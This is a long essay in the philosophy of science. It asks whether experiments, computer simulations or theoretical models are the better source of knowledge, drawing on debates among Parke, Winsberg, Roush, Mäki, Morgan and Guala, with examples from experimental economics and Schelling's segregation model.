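# Experiments, simulations and theoretical models: whether one is a better source of knowledge, and what models are for in social science

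## What is being compared, and what "better" could mean

Scientists often learn about one thing by studying another. A pharmacologist doses mice to find out about people, and an economist writes down equations for an imaginary market to find out about real ones. Mäki, a philosopher of economics, calls this "surrogate reasoning" and counts theoretical modelling, laboratory experiment and computer simulation as forms of it. Computer simulation, the youngest of the three, began in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and has since spread to most of the natural and social sciences. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush points out in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation* (2017) that the opinion that simulation is an inferior way of gaining knowledge is as old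 as the method. Philosophers of science still disagree about whether that opinion is right, partly because they don't all mean the same thing by it.

Suppose three researchers want to know why neighbourhoods divide by race or income even where few residents want them to. The first brings people into a laboratory, gives each a colour and a place to stand, rewards them for having enough neighbours of their own colour, and watches where they move. In a study roughly like this, *Sequential vs. Simultaneous Schelling Models*, Benito and colleagues found that their subjects ended up segregated whether they chose places one after another or all at once. More recently, in *Using Gamified Experiments to Tame Complexity*, Nicolás Olivé, Prignano and colleagues (2025) turned the problem into a board game and studied the strategies of players trying to keep segregation low and happiness high. The second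 researcher writes a program in which coloured squares on a grid move whenever too few of their neighbours match them, as in the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model. The third imagines a city with two groups of residents who have mild preferences about their neighbours, and works out on paper what would follow.

The *object of study* is what a researcher examines, here a roomful of players, a running program, or a set of assumptions about an imaginary city. None of the three researchers has looked at an actual city. The *target* is the thing in the world that the researcher wants to learn about by examining the object, here how households sort themselves in real towns. A *model* is something a researcher examines as a stand-in for a target. The program and the imaginary city are plainly models, but it is less obvious whether the roomful of players is one.

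### The gap between object and target

Experimenters, like people who work with models, can face a gap between the object they study and the target they want to learn about. *A tale of two methods* (Winsberg 2009) gives the example of two physicists who study how a pair of fluids interact at supersonic speeds. One sends shock waves through a tank of fluid, and the other programs a computer simulation based on the theory of fluid dynamics. If both want to learn about the jets of gas that form near black holes, the experimenter needs an argument for drawing conclusions about jets from the tank, just as the programmer does for the simulation, because the tank is nothing like a jet in size and very little like one in composition. Mendel was in the same position with his peas if he wanted to understand heredity in general.

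Sometimes the object and the target are the same, as when a field biologist studies every animal in a small population to learn about just that population. Emily Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, mentions such cases and adds that they are far from the norm.

The philosopher Isabelle Peschard objects to this way of describing experiments. On her view, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the target of an experiment on laboratory worms is the worm, and genetics in general is only the motive. The computer, however, is never the target of a simulation. She has a point, because an experiment on worms teaches us about worms even if it teaches us nothing else. But her redescription only moves the inference from worms to other organisms outside the experiment, and anyone who wants the general conclusion still has to defend that inference.

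Parke (2015), in *Experiments, Simulations, and Lessons from Experimental Evolution*, takes an experiment to be an intervention in a physical system. For example, the seventeenth-century naturalist Francesco Redi tested whether meat breeds maggots by putting samples in jars, sealing some with paper and twine and leaving others open. He found no maggots in the sealed jars. An astronomer who points a telescope at a planet only observes, because doing so has no effect on the planet. The laboratory study of segregation is an experiment by this test, since the researcher sets the rewards and sees how the players respond. A programmer also intervenes on a physical system, the computer, and some philosophers have concluded that simulations are therefore experiments. In ordinary usage, though, "experiment" covers only interventions on people, organisms and materials. The dispute about which method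 is better depends on this narrower usage, because it treats experiments and simulations as different methods.

Any of these studies can lack internal or external validity. *Internal validity* is the degree to which a study supports its conclusion about its own object. A laboratory experiment loses it if the players were copying their friends and ignoring the rewards, a simulation if the program has a bug, and a theoretical model if the algebra has a mistake. *External validity* is the degree to which a conclusion about the object also holds of the target. Donald Campbell drew this distinction in 1957 in his work on experiments in social settings. A simulation or an experiment can have perfect internal validity and still teach us nothing about Chicago. In the experiment, for example, players move across a board for free, whereas a family that moves house has to think about rents and schools.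 Everyone in the debate accepts that both methods need external validity, but they disagree about whether it is easier to achieve with experiments.

### Two senses of "simulation"

Parke warns that "simulation" can be used narrowly, for the study of a computational model that changes over time as it runs, or broadly, for the study of any model, whether mathematical, computational or physical.

The choice between the narrow and broad senses of "simulation" matters because, in the broad sense, a study can be both an experiment and a simulation. When an engineer tests a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel, real air blows over a real wing, so the test is not a simulation in the narrow sense. It is one in the broad sense, because the small aeroplane stands in for a large one. A pharmacologist's mouse trial is an experiment by anybody's definition, and if the mouse stands in for a human patient, the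 trial is also a simulation in the broad sense. The claim that experiments are better than simulations would then require the mouse trial to be better than itself.

Part of this can be disputed. Parke notes that some philosophers deny that laboratory organisms are models in the way that a theorist's equations are. But many other physical stand-ins raise no such doubts. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working hydraulic scale model of San Francisco Bay to study possible engineering works there, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as a simulation without a computer.

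Parke concludes that no clear line separates experiment from simulation in the broad sense. Winsberg thinks there is one, and looks for it in the reasons researchers give for trusting their stand-ins. The physicist with the tank argues that the tank and the gas jet are the same kind of system in the respects that matter. The physicist with the computer relies instead on principles for building models of the target: the theory of fluids, physical intuition about the case, and computing techniques with a record of success. Winsberg therefore classes some laboratory work as simulation. For example, physicists have used fluids to study black holes, on the ground that good mathematical models of the fluid resemble good mathematical models of the black hole. I find this a workable line, though it oddly implies that two people could run the same tank in the same way, with one experimenting and the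 other simulating.

The Stanford Encyclopedia uses "narrow" and "broad" differently from Parke. Its narrow sense covers a program that works through a mathematical model step by step, and its broad sense covers the whole study around that program, from the choice of model to the reasons for believing the result. Parke's contrast is the one that creates a problem for the slogan. The comparison is clearest in her narrow sense, which compares a computer with a laboratory. But many of the models that economists reason with never run on a computer and enter the debate only under her broad sense, so that sense is still needed.

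### Five claims of superiority

Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, argues in *Experiments versus models* (2005) that experiments offer "greater epistemic power than models" for investigating the economic world. Parke calls this kind of advantage *epistemic privilege*, meaning that a method is a better source of justified conclusions because of the kind of method it is. The term can cover at least five different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

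The mildest claim is that all scientific knowledge of the world ultimately rests on observation and experiment. Parke agrees. People know how to write good simulations because they, or others before them, observed the world. She objects only when her opponents move from this general empiricism to a verdict on which method will produce better knowledge now. That inference is mistaken, because a simulation can depend on past observations and still produce better knowledge than a new experiment would.

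Winsberg defends a slightly more specific claim, which he calls the epistemological priority of experiment. To learn from a simulation, a researcher must already have trustworthy principles for modelling the features of the target in question. Nobody trusts such principles until they have survived tests against experiments and observations, so simulation becomes possible only where experiment and observation came first. The meteorologist George Platzman made a related point at a 1960 symposium on weather prediction in Tokyo. He said that machine modelling suits systems whose workings scientists understand fairly well, and that laboratory experiments are very effective for those they don't.

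Priority also explains why a simulation cannot ordinarily provide the crucial test of a theory. A computer can calculate what the theory predicts, but the facts to compare with the prediction have to come from elsewhere. As Winsberg says, none of this makes experiments better in general. Before Newton, even a crude experiment was perhaps more reliable than any simulation could have been, because there were so few trustworthy principles to build one on, but that has long since changed. Roush, who thinks experiments are superior, agrees that priority is too weak to establish this.

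A careful simulation of a simple, familiar system can justify its conclusion as well as a good experiment on a complicated, unfamiliar one, so hardly anyone would explicitly defend the claim that every experiment is better than every simulation. Roush also considers a weaker claim, that for every simulation, some possible experiment would be better. This is probably true but uninteresting, since for every experiment, some possible simulation of something else would presumably be better.

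Roush's own claim compares the two methods on the same question, with other things equal, including what the researchers know beforehand. This is much harder to dismiss, because it excludes comparisons such as an expert's simulation of the planets with a novice's experiment on a crowd.

Finally, someone may claim only that experiments are the better choice in a particular field at present. Parke accepts this. Biologists know too little about how a new combination of drugs will act in the human body to prefer a computer model of the body to a trial in mice or, better still, in human volunteers. She objects to people who dismiss research because "it's only a simulation", without asking what the researchers knew and what they were trying to find out.

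### Cost, feasibility and the reverse question

Researchers often choose simulation for reasons unrelated to the strength of its results. A simulation can save money on laboratory supplies and labour, and it can run through many generations of a population while a living one is still growing. Some experiments are impossible, such as those that would need a black hole in the laboratory. Others would be wrong, such as assigning families to neighbourhoods at random to test a theory of segregation. These are good reasons to simulate, but they do not show that a simulation justifies its conclusion better than the experiment would have.

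Much of the disagreement is about whether to count experiments that nobody can carry out. Winsberg argues that a good simulation of the solar system, which calculates orbits from Newton's laws, gives better grounds for conclusions about the planets than almost any experimental set-up he can imagine. Roush replies to examples of this type that they compare simulations with the experiments people are *able* to do, which leaves open what an experiment would show if someone could carry it out. Both can be right. A simulation may well be the best option for a scientist choosing among feasible studies, while a philosopher asking what experiments can deliver in principle may include ones that nobody will ever perform.

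In Parke's chemical example, a simulation is as good a source of knowledge as a feasible experiment, but not a better one. Chemists understand bonding well enough to calculate how swapping one atom for another will change the angles in a familiar molecule. Carrying out the swap in a laboratory would cost more and would not put them in a better position to answer the question.

Parke's stronger case is a 2012 study by Thomas Keller and colleagues of populations with high mutation rates. Simple models that balance mutation against selection sometimes mispredict the level of fitness at which a population settles, and Keller's group wanted to know which other evolutionary processes might be responsible. They used simulated organisms that were not meant to match any living species. Parke argues that the fittest genotypes would have been far harder to identify and measure in a flask of real microbes,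 so the researchers would have lost control they needed in exchange for realism that was arguably unnecessary. The study is a good case for simulation but a weaker refutation of Roush, who claims that experiments are superior only for answering definite questions about the actual world, not for finding possible explanations.

The three papers at the centre of this debate start from different problems. Parke argues that calling a study an experiment or a simulation does not, by itself, settle how much anyone can learn from it. Mäki (2005), in *Models are experiments, experiments are models*, argues that many theoretical models are thought experiments, and that many ordinary experiments are models made of physical material. The economist Robert Sugden (2000), in *Credible worlds*, asks how a model of an invented world can explain anything about the real one.

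## Mäki's claim that models are experiments and experiments are models

Mäki's 2005 paper claims only that many models are experiments and many experiments are models, though its title is unqualified. He defines both terms and then argues that what we call a model often fits the definition of an experiment, and vice versa.

### The argument

Mäki defines a model as something, M, that an agent A uses to represent a target system S for a purpose P. A tank of fluid becomes a model when a physicist uses it to find out about gas jets, but isn't one while it sits unused in a storeroom. There must also be a question of whether M resembles S in the respects that matter for P. A model of the housing market can fail to resemble the market in those respects and still be a model of it, though a bad one.

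Mäki reports in a note that Sugden objected to the resemblance requirement. Sugden thinks it is enough that the modeller intends M to resemble S. In a later paper, *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems*, Mäki (2009) argues that the modeller decides what stands in for what, but that whether the resemblance exists depends on the target, and a model needs a realistic chance of resembling its target. If someone sincerely intended a pack of tarot cards to resemble the bond market, the cards would count as a model under Sugden's condition but not under Mäki's. The two conditions rarely give different results outside such hopeless cases, so the rest of the argument doesn't depend on who is right.

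Mäki sees an experiment as an arrangement that tries to isolate a fragment of the world by controlling the causally relevant things outside it. *Isolation* here means shutting out other influences so that a few factors can be studied alone.

The laboratory players in the segregation study meet the definition of a model. A researcher uses them to stand in for households, and anyone who hears of the study will ask whether they behave like households. Many theoretical models also meet the definition of an experiment. In one of Mäki's examples, an astronomer studies the pull between the sun and a single planet by assuming that the other planets and moons exert no force. In another, an economist studies international trade by assuming two countries that each make one good and trade only with each other. These assumptions keep other influences away from the thing under study, as a sealed jar keeps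 flies away from meat in an experiment.

Many experiments are models and many models are experiments, but not all. An experiment whose object is also its target isn't a model of anything, and an equation that only summarises past data may isolate nothing, so it may not be an experiment. Mäki's claim also depends on taking isolation to be the essential part of experimenting. Parke requires an intervention in a physical system, so by her definition a thought experiment is not an experiment. A reader who agrees with her can still accept that experiments are often models while rejecting the claim that models are experiments.

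### One market, isolated twice

Mäki still sees two differences between experiments and theoretical models. An experimenter shuts out other influences by manipulating physical things, whereas a theorist does so by making assumptions. Because making assumptions is much easier, the theorist can shut out those influences more completely.

A market for a single good shows both. On paper, the theorist assumes that each buyer attaches a money value to each unit and each seller has a cost of supplying it. Everyone wants as much profit as possible, trading takes no effort, and nobody minds what anyone else earns. The theorist leaves out fashion, advertising and spite, then works out how much people would buy and sell at each price and finds the price at which the two amounts are equal.

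An experimenter who wants to create the same market in a room has to deal with participants' own tastes. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, Vernon Smith (1980) describes how to solve this by having participants trade an abstract commodity that has value only because the experimenter will pay for it. Suppose a buyer's card lists payments of $5 for the first unit, $4 for the second and $3 for the third. If the price is $3.50, a buyer who wants money will buy two units and make a $2 profit, because buying a third would lose 50 cents.

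In general, let R(q) be the total cash the buyer receives for q units, p the price, and U the buyer's utility from money. The buyer chooses q to maximise U(R(q) − pq). At the maximum, (R′(q) − p) × U′ = 0. As long as more money is better, U′ is positive, so R′(q) must equal p. This means the buyer stops when the payment for one more unit equals its price. Since this condition doesn't depend on U, the experimenter knows the buyer's demand at every price without knowing how much the buyer enjoys money.

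The method works only under certain conditions. Smith listed four in 1982, and Healy explains them with examples in the course slides *ExpEcon Methods*. Each corresponds to one of the theorist's assumptions.

| Condition | In the laboratory | On paper |
|---|---|---|
| Non-satiation | Subjects always prefer more of the reward | Utility rises with money |
| Saliency | Subjects' earnings depend on what they do, and they understand how; a fee for turning up does not count | Profit depends on trades, and traders know how |
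| Dominance | The pay outweighs effort, boredom and any other private cost or pleasure | Trading and thinking cost nothing |
| Privacy | Subjects know only their own payoffs | Traders care only about their own profit |

A theorist's assumptions hold in the model because the theorist has made them, but Smith explains that the laboratory conditions can fail. Following an auction is tiring, and the experimenter can't observe how much each subject minds the effort, so he never knows exactly what a trade is worth to them. Smith paid traders a commission of five cents on each trade to offset this. Some subjects also enjoy winning for its own sake, which does little harm if it encourages the same choices as the money. Others may envy a neighbour's earnings or want to share their own. Privacy is supposed to prevent that, though Healy asks his students whether an experimenter should want to rule out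 concern for others. If fairness affects real bargaining, privacy removes part of what the experimenter wanted to learn about.

Theoretical models isolate factors more tightly than experiments do. In an imagined world, as Mäki says, the outcome depends only on what the modeller puts in, while in a real city all sorts of disturbances can change it. Even a physical copy of the imagined world can be disturbed, as when a small child knocks the coins off the checkerboard. But tighter isolation is not always more informative. A theorist who assumes that trading takes no effort will learn nothing about whether effort matters, whereas an experimenter who fails to exclude effort may see it affect prices.

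### Testing as a chain of models

Mäki describes more steps between theory and experiment than the usual picture of testing, in which an experiment checks a theory's prediction. A theory is usually too general to yield specific predictions, so economists build a theoretical model from it. Experimenters build a physical counterpart of that model in the laboratory, then turn the raw data into a *data model*, a tidied summary such as the average price in each round. Each of these matches the next only roughly, which makes it hard to say what a failed test has refuted.

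Two of Smith's experiments illustrate this well. A familiar theory holds that prices rise when buyers want more than sellers offer. Kenneth Arrow had made this precise by assuming that demand grows linearly and that prices respond to a shortage in a similarly simple way. He proved that the price would then always stay below the level that clears the market. Smith ran spoken auctions with 27 people in one experiment and 47 in the other, and raised demand between rounds by dealing the buyers new cards. In the first three rounds, 26 of the 30 trades were at or below the market-clearing price. The pattern later reversed, with only one trade in the fifth round of the first experiment and three of thirteen in the sixth round of the second falling below that price. Smith's explanation is that traders had got used to rising prices and begun to expect further rises.

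Arrow's model had failed as a description of these traders, but it is less clear what else had failed. The general theory doesn't require straight lines. Smith had represented time as a few rounds, and he tested the average price with a statistical method that has its own assumptions. The experiment also relied on what Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, calls auxiliary hypotheses, for example that the pay was adequate and the instructions clear. When a prediction fails, it follows only that the theory and everything added to it can't all be true. Smith's explanation is plausible, but he needed further judgement to single out expectations as the cause of the failure.

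Experimental economists have also disagreed with their critics about what an experiment represents. In *Will Economics Become an Experimental Science?*, a presidential address to the Southern Economic Association, Plott (1991) defended a field that had grown from two or three papers a year in the early 1970s to about a hundred. He argued that an experiment may be a model of a theory, and that we should then judge it by what it teaches about the theory, regardless of how closely it resembles any naturally occurring economy. In Mäki's formula, S is then a theoretical model, and the experiment should leave out any feature of real markets that the theory leaves out.

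Smith had made a similar argument. If a critic complains that a laboratory market lacks some feature of real markets, and the theory lacks it too, the complaint applies to the theory as much as to the experiment. Astronomers tested relativity by checking whether stars near the edge of the sun appeared to shift during a total eclipse, and nobody objected that eclipses are rare.

This is a good defence against the charge of artificiality, but it limits what such an experiment can establish. Sitzia and Sugden show this in *Implementing theoretical models in the laboratory*, using Hal Varian's 1980 model of shop sales. Some customers know which shop is cheapest and others pick a shop at random. If the shops play a Nash equilibrium, in which none can gain by changing its strategy alone, they vary their prices at random. Surprisingly, with more shops, the customers who pick at random pay more on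 average.

John Morgan, Henrik Orzen and Martin Sefton tested a version of the model in the laboratory in 2006. Students played the shops in groups of two or four and chose prices from 0 to 100 over ninety rounds. A computer played the customers exactly as the model describes them. The predicted effects broadly appeared, including the surprising one.

Sitzia and Sugden ask what the students' behaviour could have confirmed. The experimenters had built in the customers, the costs and the rules, so the only part of the model that could fail was the assumption that sellers would reach the equilibrium. Economists use that assumption in models of many things besides shops. The experimenters also shuffled the groups every round so that sellers could not learn to keep prices high together. This was sensible for a test of the equilibrium, but real shops face the same rivals every week. If the experimenters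 had replaced the students with programmed sellers as well, they would have tested only Varian's mathematics.

The same thing happened with a model of *information cascades*, in which people sensibly ignore their own information and copy those who chose before them. Its inventors offered it as an explanation of fads and sudden political change. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested it in 1997 with groups of six students who guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each student drew one marble in private and heard the earlier guesses. In 56 cases, the student's own marble favoured one urn but correct reasoning from all the evidence favoured the other, and in 41 of these the student chose the other urn. This supports the assumption that people reason well about probabilities in such a setting. It is little evidence about fads, because Anderson and Holt deliberately designed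 the experiment to remove any pleasure in doing what others do.

Sitzia and Sugden don't conclude that these experiments were worthless. A model that relies on equilibrium play loses some credibility if people fail to reach equilibrium under good conditions, and gains some if they succeed. But to draw conclusions about real shops, a researcher still needs evidence that real shopkeepers are in a situation like the one in the model. Plott's position is right for tests of a theory, but others would still have to gather that evidence.

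### What has to resemble the target

When the target is part of the world, the researcher still has to say in what respect the model should resemble it. Mäki considers three candidates: the outcomes people observe, what would happen if the factor of interest were isolated, and the causal mechanism at work. A feather falling in air shows how they differ. A physicist's model without air resistance predicts the observed outcome badly, but it can still correctly describe how the feather would fall in a vacuum and how gravity pulls it down.

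A model is easiest to check against observed outcomes, but they can mislead. A good model of one influence will mispredict wherever other influences are strong, and a bad model may predict well by luck. It is fairer to judge a model that isolates one influence by how well it matches what would happen if that influence acted alone, but someone can check this directly only if they can create the isolation. Physicists can pump the air out of a tube, and economists can sometimes do something similar in a laboratory. In these cases, a physical experiment provides evidence that a theoretical model can't provide on its own.

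In his 2009 paper, Mäki concentrates on the mechanism. By this standard, we can learn something about Detroit from Schelling's checkerboard, despite their other differences, if the process that divides the board also operates in the city. But we cannot infer a mechanism from its results, since a city may be segregated because of mild individual preferences or for some other reason. Mäki concedes that the checkerboard by itself identifies only a possible mechanism.

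Since a model can resemble its target in one respect and not in others, someone has to say which respect is meant. This is one reason Mäki expanded his formula. The 2009 version adds the modeller's audience and a *commentary*, which explains, in print or in speech, what the model is for and which resemblances count. The commentary may change with the audience. Mäki suspects, for example, that Schelling played down what his model could show to give critics less to attack. In a later version, in *Contested Modeling*, Mäki also separates a model from its descriptions, so that equations, a diagram and a story can all describe the same imagined market.

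In 2005 Mäki called models "substitute systems". By 2009 he called them *surrogate systems* if people examine them to learn about a target, and kept *substitute* for those that people examine with no interest in whether they resemble anything. Examining a surrogate is an attempt to learn about the world, even if it fails because the surrogate doesn't resemble its target. Critics have long accused economists of studying substitutes, and Mäki admits that the charge is hard to settle, because an economist can always reply that the connection to reality is indirect or will come later.

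The distinction also matters for Plott's position. If nobody compares Varian's model with real shops, an experiment built to match the model is no closer to real shops than the model is.

### Whether an assumption controls anything

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Isolation Is Not Characteristic of Models*, makes the most direct attack on the other half of Mäki's title, that models are experiments. He argues that an experimenter starts from a real situation and removes things from it. Economists who study asset markets in a laboratory can name the feature of ordinary markets they have removed, such as dividends that differ between investors. Schelling started with neither a city nor a description of one. By his own account, he moved coins about on a board until he got patterns that interested him. If he removed nothing, it seems odd to say that he isolated anything.

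Mäki had already answered a similar complaint from Sugden, who holds that theorists construct their models rather than isolating parts of reality. Mäki replies that isolation is a feature of the finished model, however the modeller arrived at it. Schelling's city has no collective action or big differences in income, so these cannot affect the result. An assumption may even remove something while seeming to add something unreal. Perfect information looks like a superhuman mental power, but it serves to remove the search for information from the model. Similarly, chemists sometimes purify a substance by adding something to it.

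This is a fair answer about how models come to be, but it doesn't remove the difference that Grüne-Yanoff finds between the two kinds of control. Physical materials limit what an experimenter can do. Animals tolerate only so much of a drug, and people respond to an opponent only if they know there is one. Experimenters learn from manipulations that fail for such reasons. Nothing similar could have stopped Schelling from choosing a checkerboard or any rule he liked for moving the coins. An experimenter who imposes Smith's privacy condition by hiding everyone's payoffs may still find that envy affects the trades, whereas a theorist who assumes there is no envy is certain to exclude it from the model. That assumption controls what follows from the model, but it doesn't change the causes that operate in markets, and it can't show that the remaining causes would work in the same way without the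 ones left out.

That last point matters more in economics than in physics. Physicists have good reason to think that gravity and air resistance are separate forces, so they can drop one and still describe the other correctly. Economists have fewer such reasons. Lehtinen reports in *Uskali Mäki's realist philosophy of economics* that the economist Tony Lawson objects to isolation altogether because he thinks it presupposes a kind of closed system that does not exist in the economy. If he is right, the objection also applies to laboratory markets, since their designers assume that what they find in a closed room holds outside it. Experimenters at least observe real people, whose behaviour can go against that assumption.

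Grüne-Yanoff's best example is an assumption that falsifies what the model is supposed to isolate. Economists usually assume that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Real people often can't compare two options. Mäki could say that the assumption removes the process of making up one's mind, so that we can study the effect of preferences alone. But a standard utility function gives each option a number, and any two numbers can be compared. Without completeness there is no such function, and economists also lose the demand curves and equilibria they derive from it. A physicist who puts air resistance back into a model knows roughly what the new equation will look like, but economists have no comparable idea of what their models would look like with incomplete preferences. Some newer methods use a set of utility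 functions, but Grüne-Yanoff says it is unclear what kind of demand theory they would produce.

The example refutes the claim that all models isolate, which Grüne-Yanoff attributes to Mäki, but not the weaker claim in Mäki's abstract that many models do. It also suggests a practical test. If a theorist can relax an assumption and see what changes, it makes sense to say that the assumption was holding something constant. If relaxing it leaves no model to study, the assumption was part of the equipment.

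Mäki allows for this difference when he lists the ways of defending a false assumption, such as that buyers and sellers have the same information. An economist may say that the differences in information are too small to matter, or that the model applies only to markets where they are. The economist may also say that the assumption is an early step, to be dropped in a later version, or that the mathematics is unmanageable without it. Only this last defence gives no reason to think that the assumption isolates anything, and Mäki agrees that the critics are right if the assumption also distorts something important.

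If many models are experiments in Mäki's sense, "it's only a model" is a poor reason for preferring a laboratory market to a theoretical one. Each needs an argument that it resembles its target, though the two arguments may not be equally strong. Mäki himself, in a 1996 passage that Grüne-Yanoff quotes, said that theoretical isolation imitates only "a limited portion of the logical structure" of experimental research. Mary Morgan, who denies that models are experiments, can therefore accept most of his comparison. In *Experiments versus models*, she argues that experiments have an advantage because an experimenter brings a piece of the real world into the laboratory, while a modeller builds an artificial world to represent it. Mäki's definitions leave this difference open.

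## The argument that experiments share the world's materials

Morgan argues that experiments have an advantage over models because they share the materials of the world they study. Students in a laboratory market are people making decisions about money, like traders outside the laboratory, while an economist's model is made of equations. In *Experiments versus models*, she therefore rejects Mäki's view that experiments and models both relate to their targets by resemblance. She says that an experiment *replicates* part of the world, while a model only represents it.

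Parke uses the term *materiality thesis* for the claim that experiments support stronger conclusions because object and target are made of the same kind of stuff. She attributes it to both Morgan and Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics who published a similar argument in 2002. Morgan and Guala start from the same contrast but reach different conclusions.

### Two versions of the argument

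Guala's example of a simulation is a tank of water that a physicist uses to study light, so he has the broad sense of "simulation" in mind. Durán (2009), in *Grados de Materialidad y Simulaciones Computacionales*, quotes the passage at length. Water waves and light waves both obey d'Alembert's wave equation, which for a wave travelling in one direction is

∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x².

In the tank, u is the height of the water at place x and time t, and the speed c depends on gravity and the depth of the water. For light, u is the strength of an electric field, and c depends on the electric and magnetic properties of whatever the light passes through. The equation is the same, but the processes it describes are different. Guala calls this a formal similarity. A beam of light in a laboratory has a *material* similarity to light elsewhere, because the same causes act in both.

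His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A researcher can learn about a target from an object only if the two behave alike in the respects that matter.
2. In an experiment, object and target consist of the same material, so the same causes produce the behaviour of both.
3. In a simulation, object and target consist of different materials and share only an abstract form.
4. Where the same causes are at work, the researcher can expect similar behaviour without describing those causes. Where only the form is shared, the researcher must know enough about the target to build that form into the object.
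5. So a good simulation requires knowledge of how the target works that a good experiment does not.

Geologists who use the program STRATAGEM to study how rock layers form must be confident that the relationships in the program approximately match those in the ground. In a passage that Roush quotes, Guala says an experimenter need not specify "the full set of structural equations governing the target system". Using materials as close as possible to the target's is supposed to account for whatever the experimenter leaves unspecified.

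This conclusion is about what researchers need to know beforehand. It doesn't say that experiments give better results, and Guala accepts that simulations can produce new knowledge too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is Morgan who goes on to infer that simulations are inferior. Her version is shorter:

1. An experiment consists of the same materials as the part of the world it replicates, whereas a model consists of other materials, mainly mathematics.
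2. Inference from one thing to another is stronger when both consist of the same materials.
3. So experiments support stronger inferences about the world than models do.

Morgan accepts that experimenters face problems of validity when they draw conclusions about the world, since people may trade differently for small sums in a quiet room. But she thinks these problems are trivial compared with a modeller's problems of realism, since the traders in a model may know everything and never make a mistake. She also points out that models have the advantage when researchers want to learn about a theory. Models and economic theories consist of the same materials, so a result in the model carries over to the theory fairly directly. Experimenters have to draw conclusions about a mathematical theory from the behaviour of people, which is partly why Smith's auctions left it unclear what had failed besides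 Arrow's model.

### Laboratory flies and loaves of bread

Morgan draws on the philosopher Rom Harré to support the second premise. In *Equipment for an Experiment* (2010), Harré distinguishes instruments, which detect or measure something in nature, from apparatus, which models something in nature so that people can study it more conveniently. In a 2003 work that Morgan quotes, he also distinguishes two kinds of apparatus.

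One kind is a *domesticated* version of a natural system. A laboratory colony of fruit flies is simpler and easier to manipulate than the flies in an orchard, but it still consists of flies. Harré says that domestication permits "strong back inference to the wild", meaning inference from the experiment to nature. The other kind, which he calls a *Bohrian complex*, combines with nature to produce phenomena that don't occur without it. Examples include the particles that physicists produce at CERN and loaves of bread, which never appear without mills and ovens. Inference back to nature is much harder here, because the apparatus and the world produce the phenomenon together.

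The boundary is vague. Some laboratory flies are mutants that could not live in the wild. Morgan suggests that in-vitro fertilisation might count as domesticated nature until doctors combine it with certain gene therapies.

Brain scanning shows that shared material is not enough to make an apparatus domesticated. Métraux and Frisch (2020), in *Some critical remarks on the epistemology of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI)*, apply Harré's ideas to scanners whose magnetic fields are tens of thousands of times stronger than the Earth's. The field makes protons in the head emit radio signals, which a computer turns into coloured images. Active regions of the brain receive more blood, which strengthens the signals. Métraux and Frisch conclude that a scanner creates the phenomena it records, so it is not a window into the brain. Yet the brain in the scanner is made of the same material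 as any other brain. Researchers can also learn something about blood flow from the signals, even though they are artificial, because they know a lot about how the signals arise.

Harré's own reason for trusting back inference is also more demanding than Morgan's premise. He says that the same kinds of material systems *and phenomena* occur both in the wild and in domestication. Someone who already knows that a phenomenon occurs in both places can infer from one to the other, but researchers often run an experiment because they don't know whether what they produce in the laboratory also happens outside.

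This makes it hard to say which kind of apparatus an economics laboratory is. Morgan is tempted to call it domesticated, but warns that "much hangs" on the label. In favour of the label, people bid and bargain in ordinary life, and Smith's spoken auctions resemble some that traders use. But his buyers wanted a worthless commodity only because he gave them cards promising money for it. Morgan also mentions Nicholas Bardsley's discussion of the argument that bringing the social world into a laboratory alters it so much that it becomes artificial. People, unlike flies, may change their behaviour because they have guessed the purpose of the study.

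The answer probably depends on the finding. Smith's traders got used to rising prices and began to expect further rises, as investors elsewhere plausibly do. The exact prices at which they traded depended on the cards he had dealt them, so we can't learn anything about other markets from them. But we need evidence from outside the laboratory to tell which findings apply elsewhere, and the fact that the traders were human doesn't provide it.

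Morgan herself describes a case where an experiment uses human subjects but loses the advantage of doing so. If the rules leave subjects no real choice, their behaviour is "over-tamed", and the economist's model determines what they do. For example, a machine would produce the same result as a person who must accept every offer above a stated price.

### Which similarities matter

The best-known critic of the thesis is Wendy Parker (not Emily Parke). In *Does matter really matter?* (2009), Parker sides with those who count computer simulation studies as experiments because the programmer intervenes on a physical machine. Winsberg reports that, by her definitions, a simulation is a sequence of states that represents another sequence of states, so a physicist can experiment on a simulation whether it runs in a tank or on a computer.

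Guala and Morgan can accept all this. Their claim is about whether the machine is made of the same material as the *target*, and a computer that simulates a gas jet is not.

Winsberg, following Parker, argues that even a perfect match in materials may be irrelevant. Engineers often simulate silicon devices on computers that contain silicon chips. The computer and the device then share a material and some physical causes, but nobody would call the study an experiment on the device. The program would run equally well on a computer made of gallium arsenide.

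Guala can reasonably reply that the shared causes must be the ones that produce the behaviour under study. The silicon in the computer carries out the calculation, but the program determines the answer. In the passage that Roush quotes, Guala already says that object and target should be alike in "most relevant respects". This reply preserves the distinction, but it requires experimenters to know which respects are relevant, and for that they must already know something about how the target works.

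Winsberg also objects that formal similarity is too easy to find. Any two sufficiently complex things are formally identical in some ways and completely different in others. He argues that formal similarity can hold only between our models of two things, as with the fluid and the black hole. Simulators and experimenters both hope that the object will properly stand in for the target, so this hope can't distinguish them.

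Roush answers that material similarities are as easy to find as formal ones. Living things and petroleum both consist largely of carbon and hydrogen, yet nobody experiments on petroleum to learn about mice. In most cases we can still tell the two sorts of similarity apart. A wooden table shares its material with a wooden chair but not its form, and a wooden camshaft shares its form with a steel one. She seems right. Even if Winsberg is right that formal similarity holds between models, that fits Guala's view well, because a simulator then needs a good model of the target.

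Winsberg also objects to using the thesis to define the two methods. If a study counts as an experiment only when object and target really share the relevant material causes, no experiment can fail to match its target. Galileo argued that a weight dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands at the foot of the mast, and that a weight dropped from a tower would also land at its base on a rotating Earth. Critics could doubt that the same causes act on a ship and on a whole planet. By this definition, they and Galileo would have disagreed about whether the ship study was an experiment.

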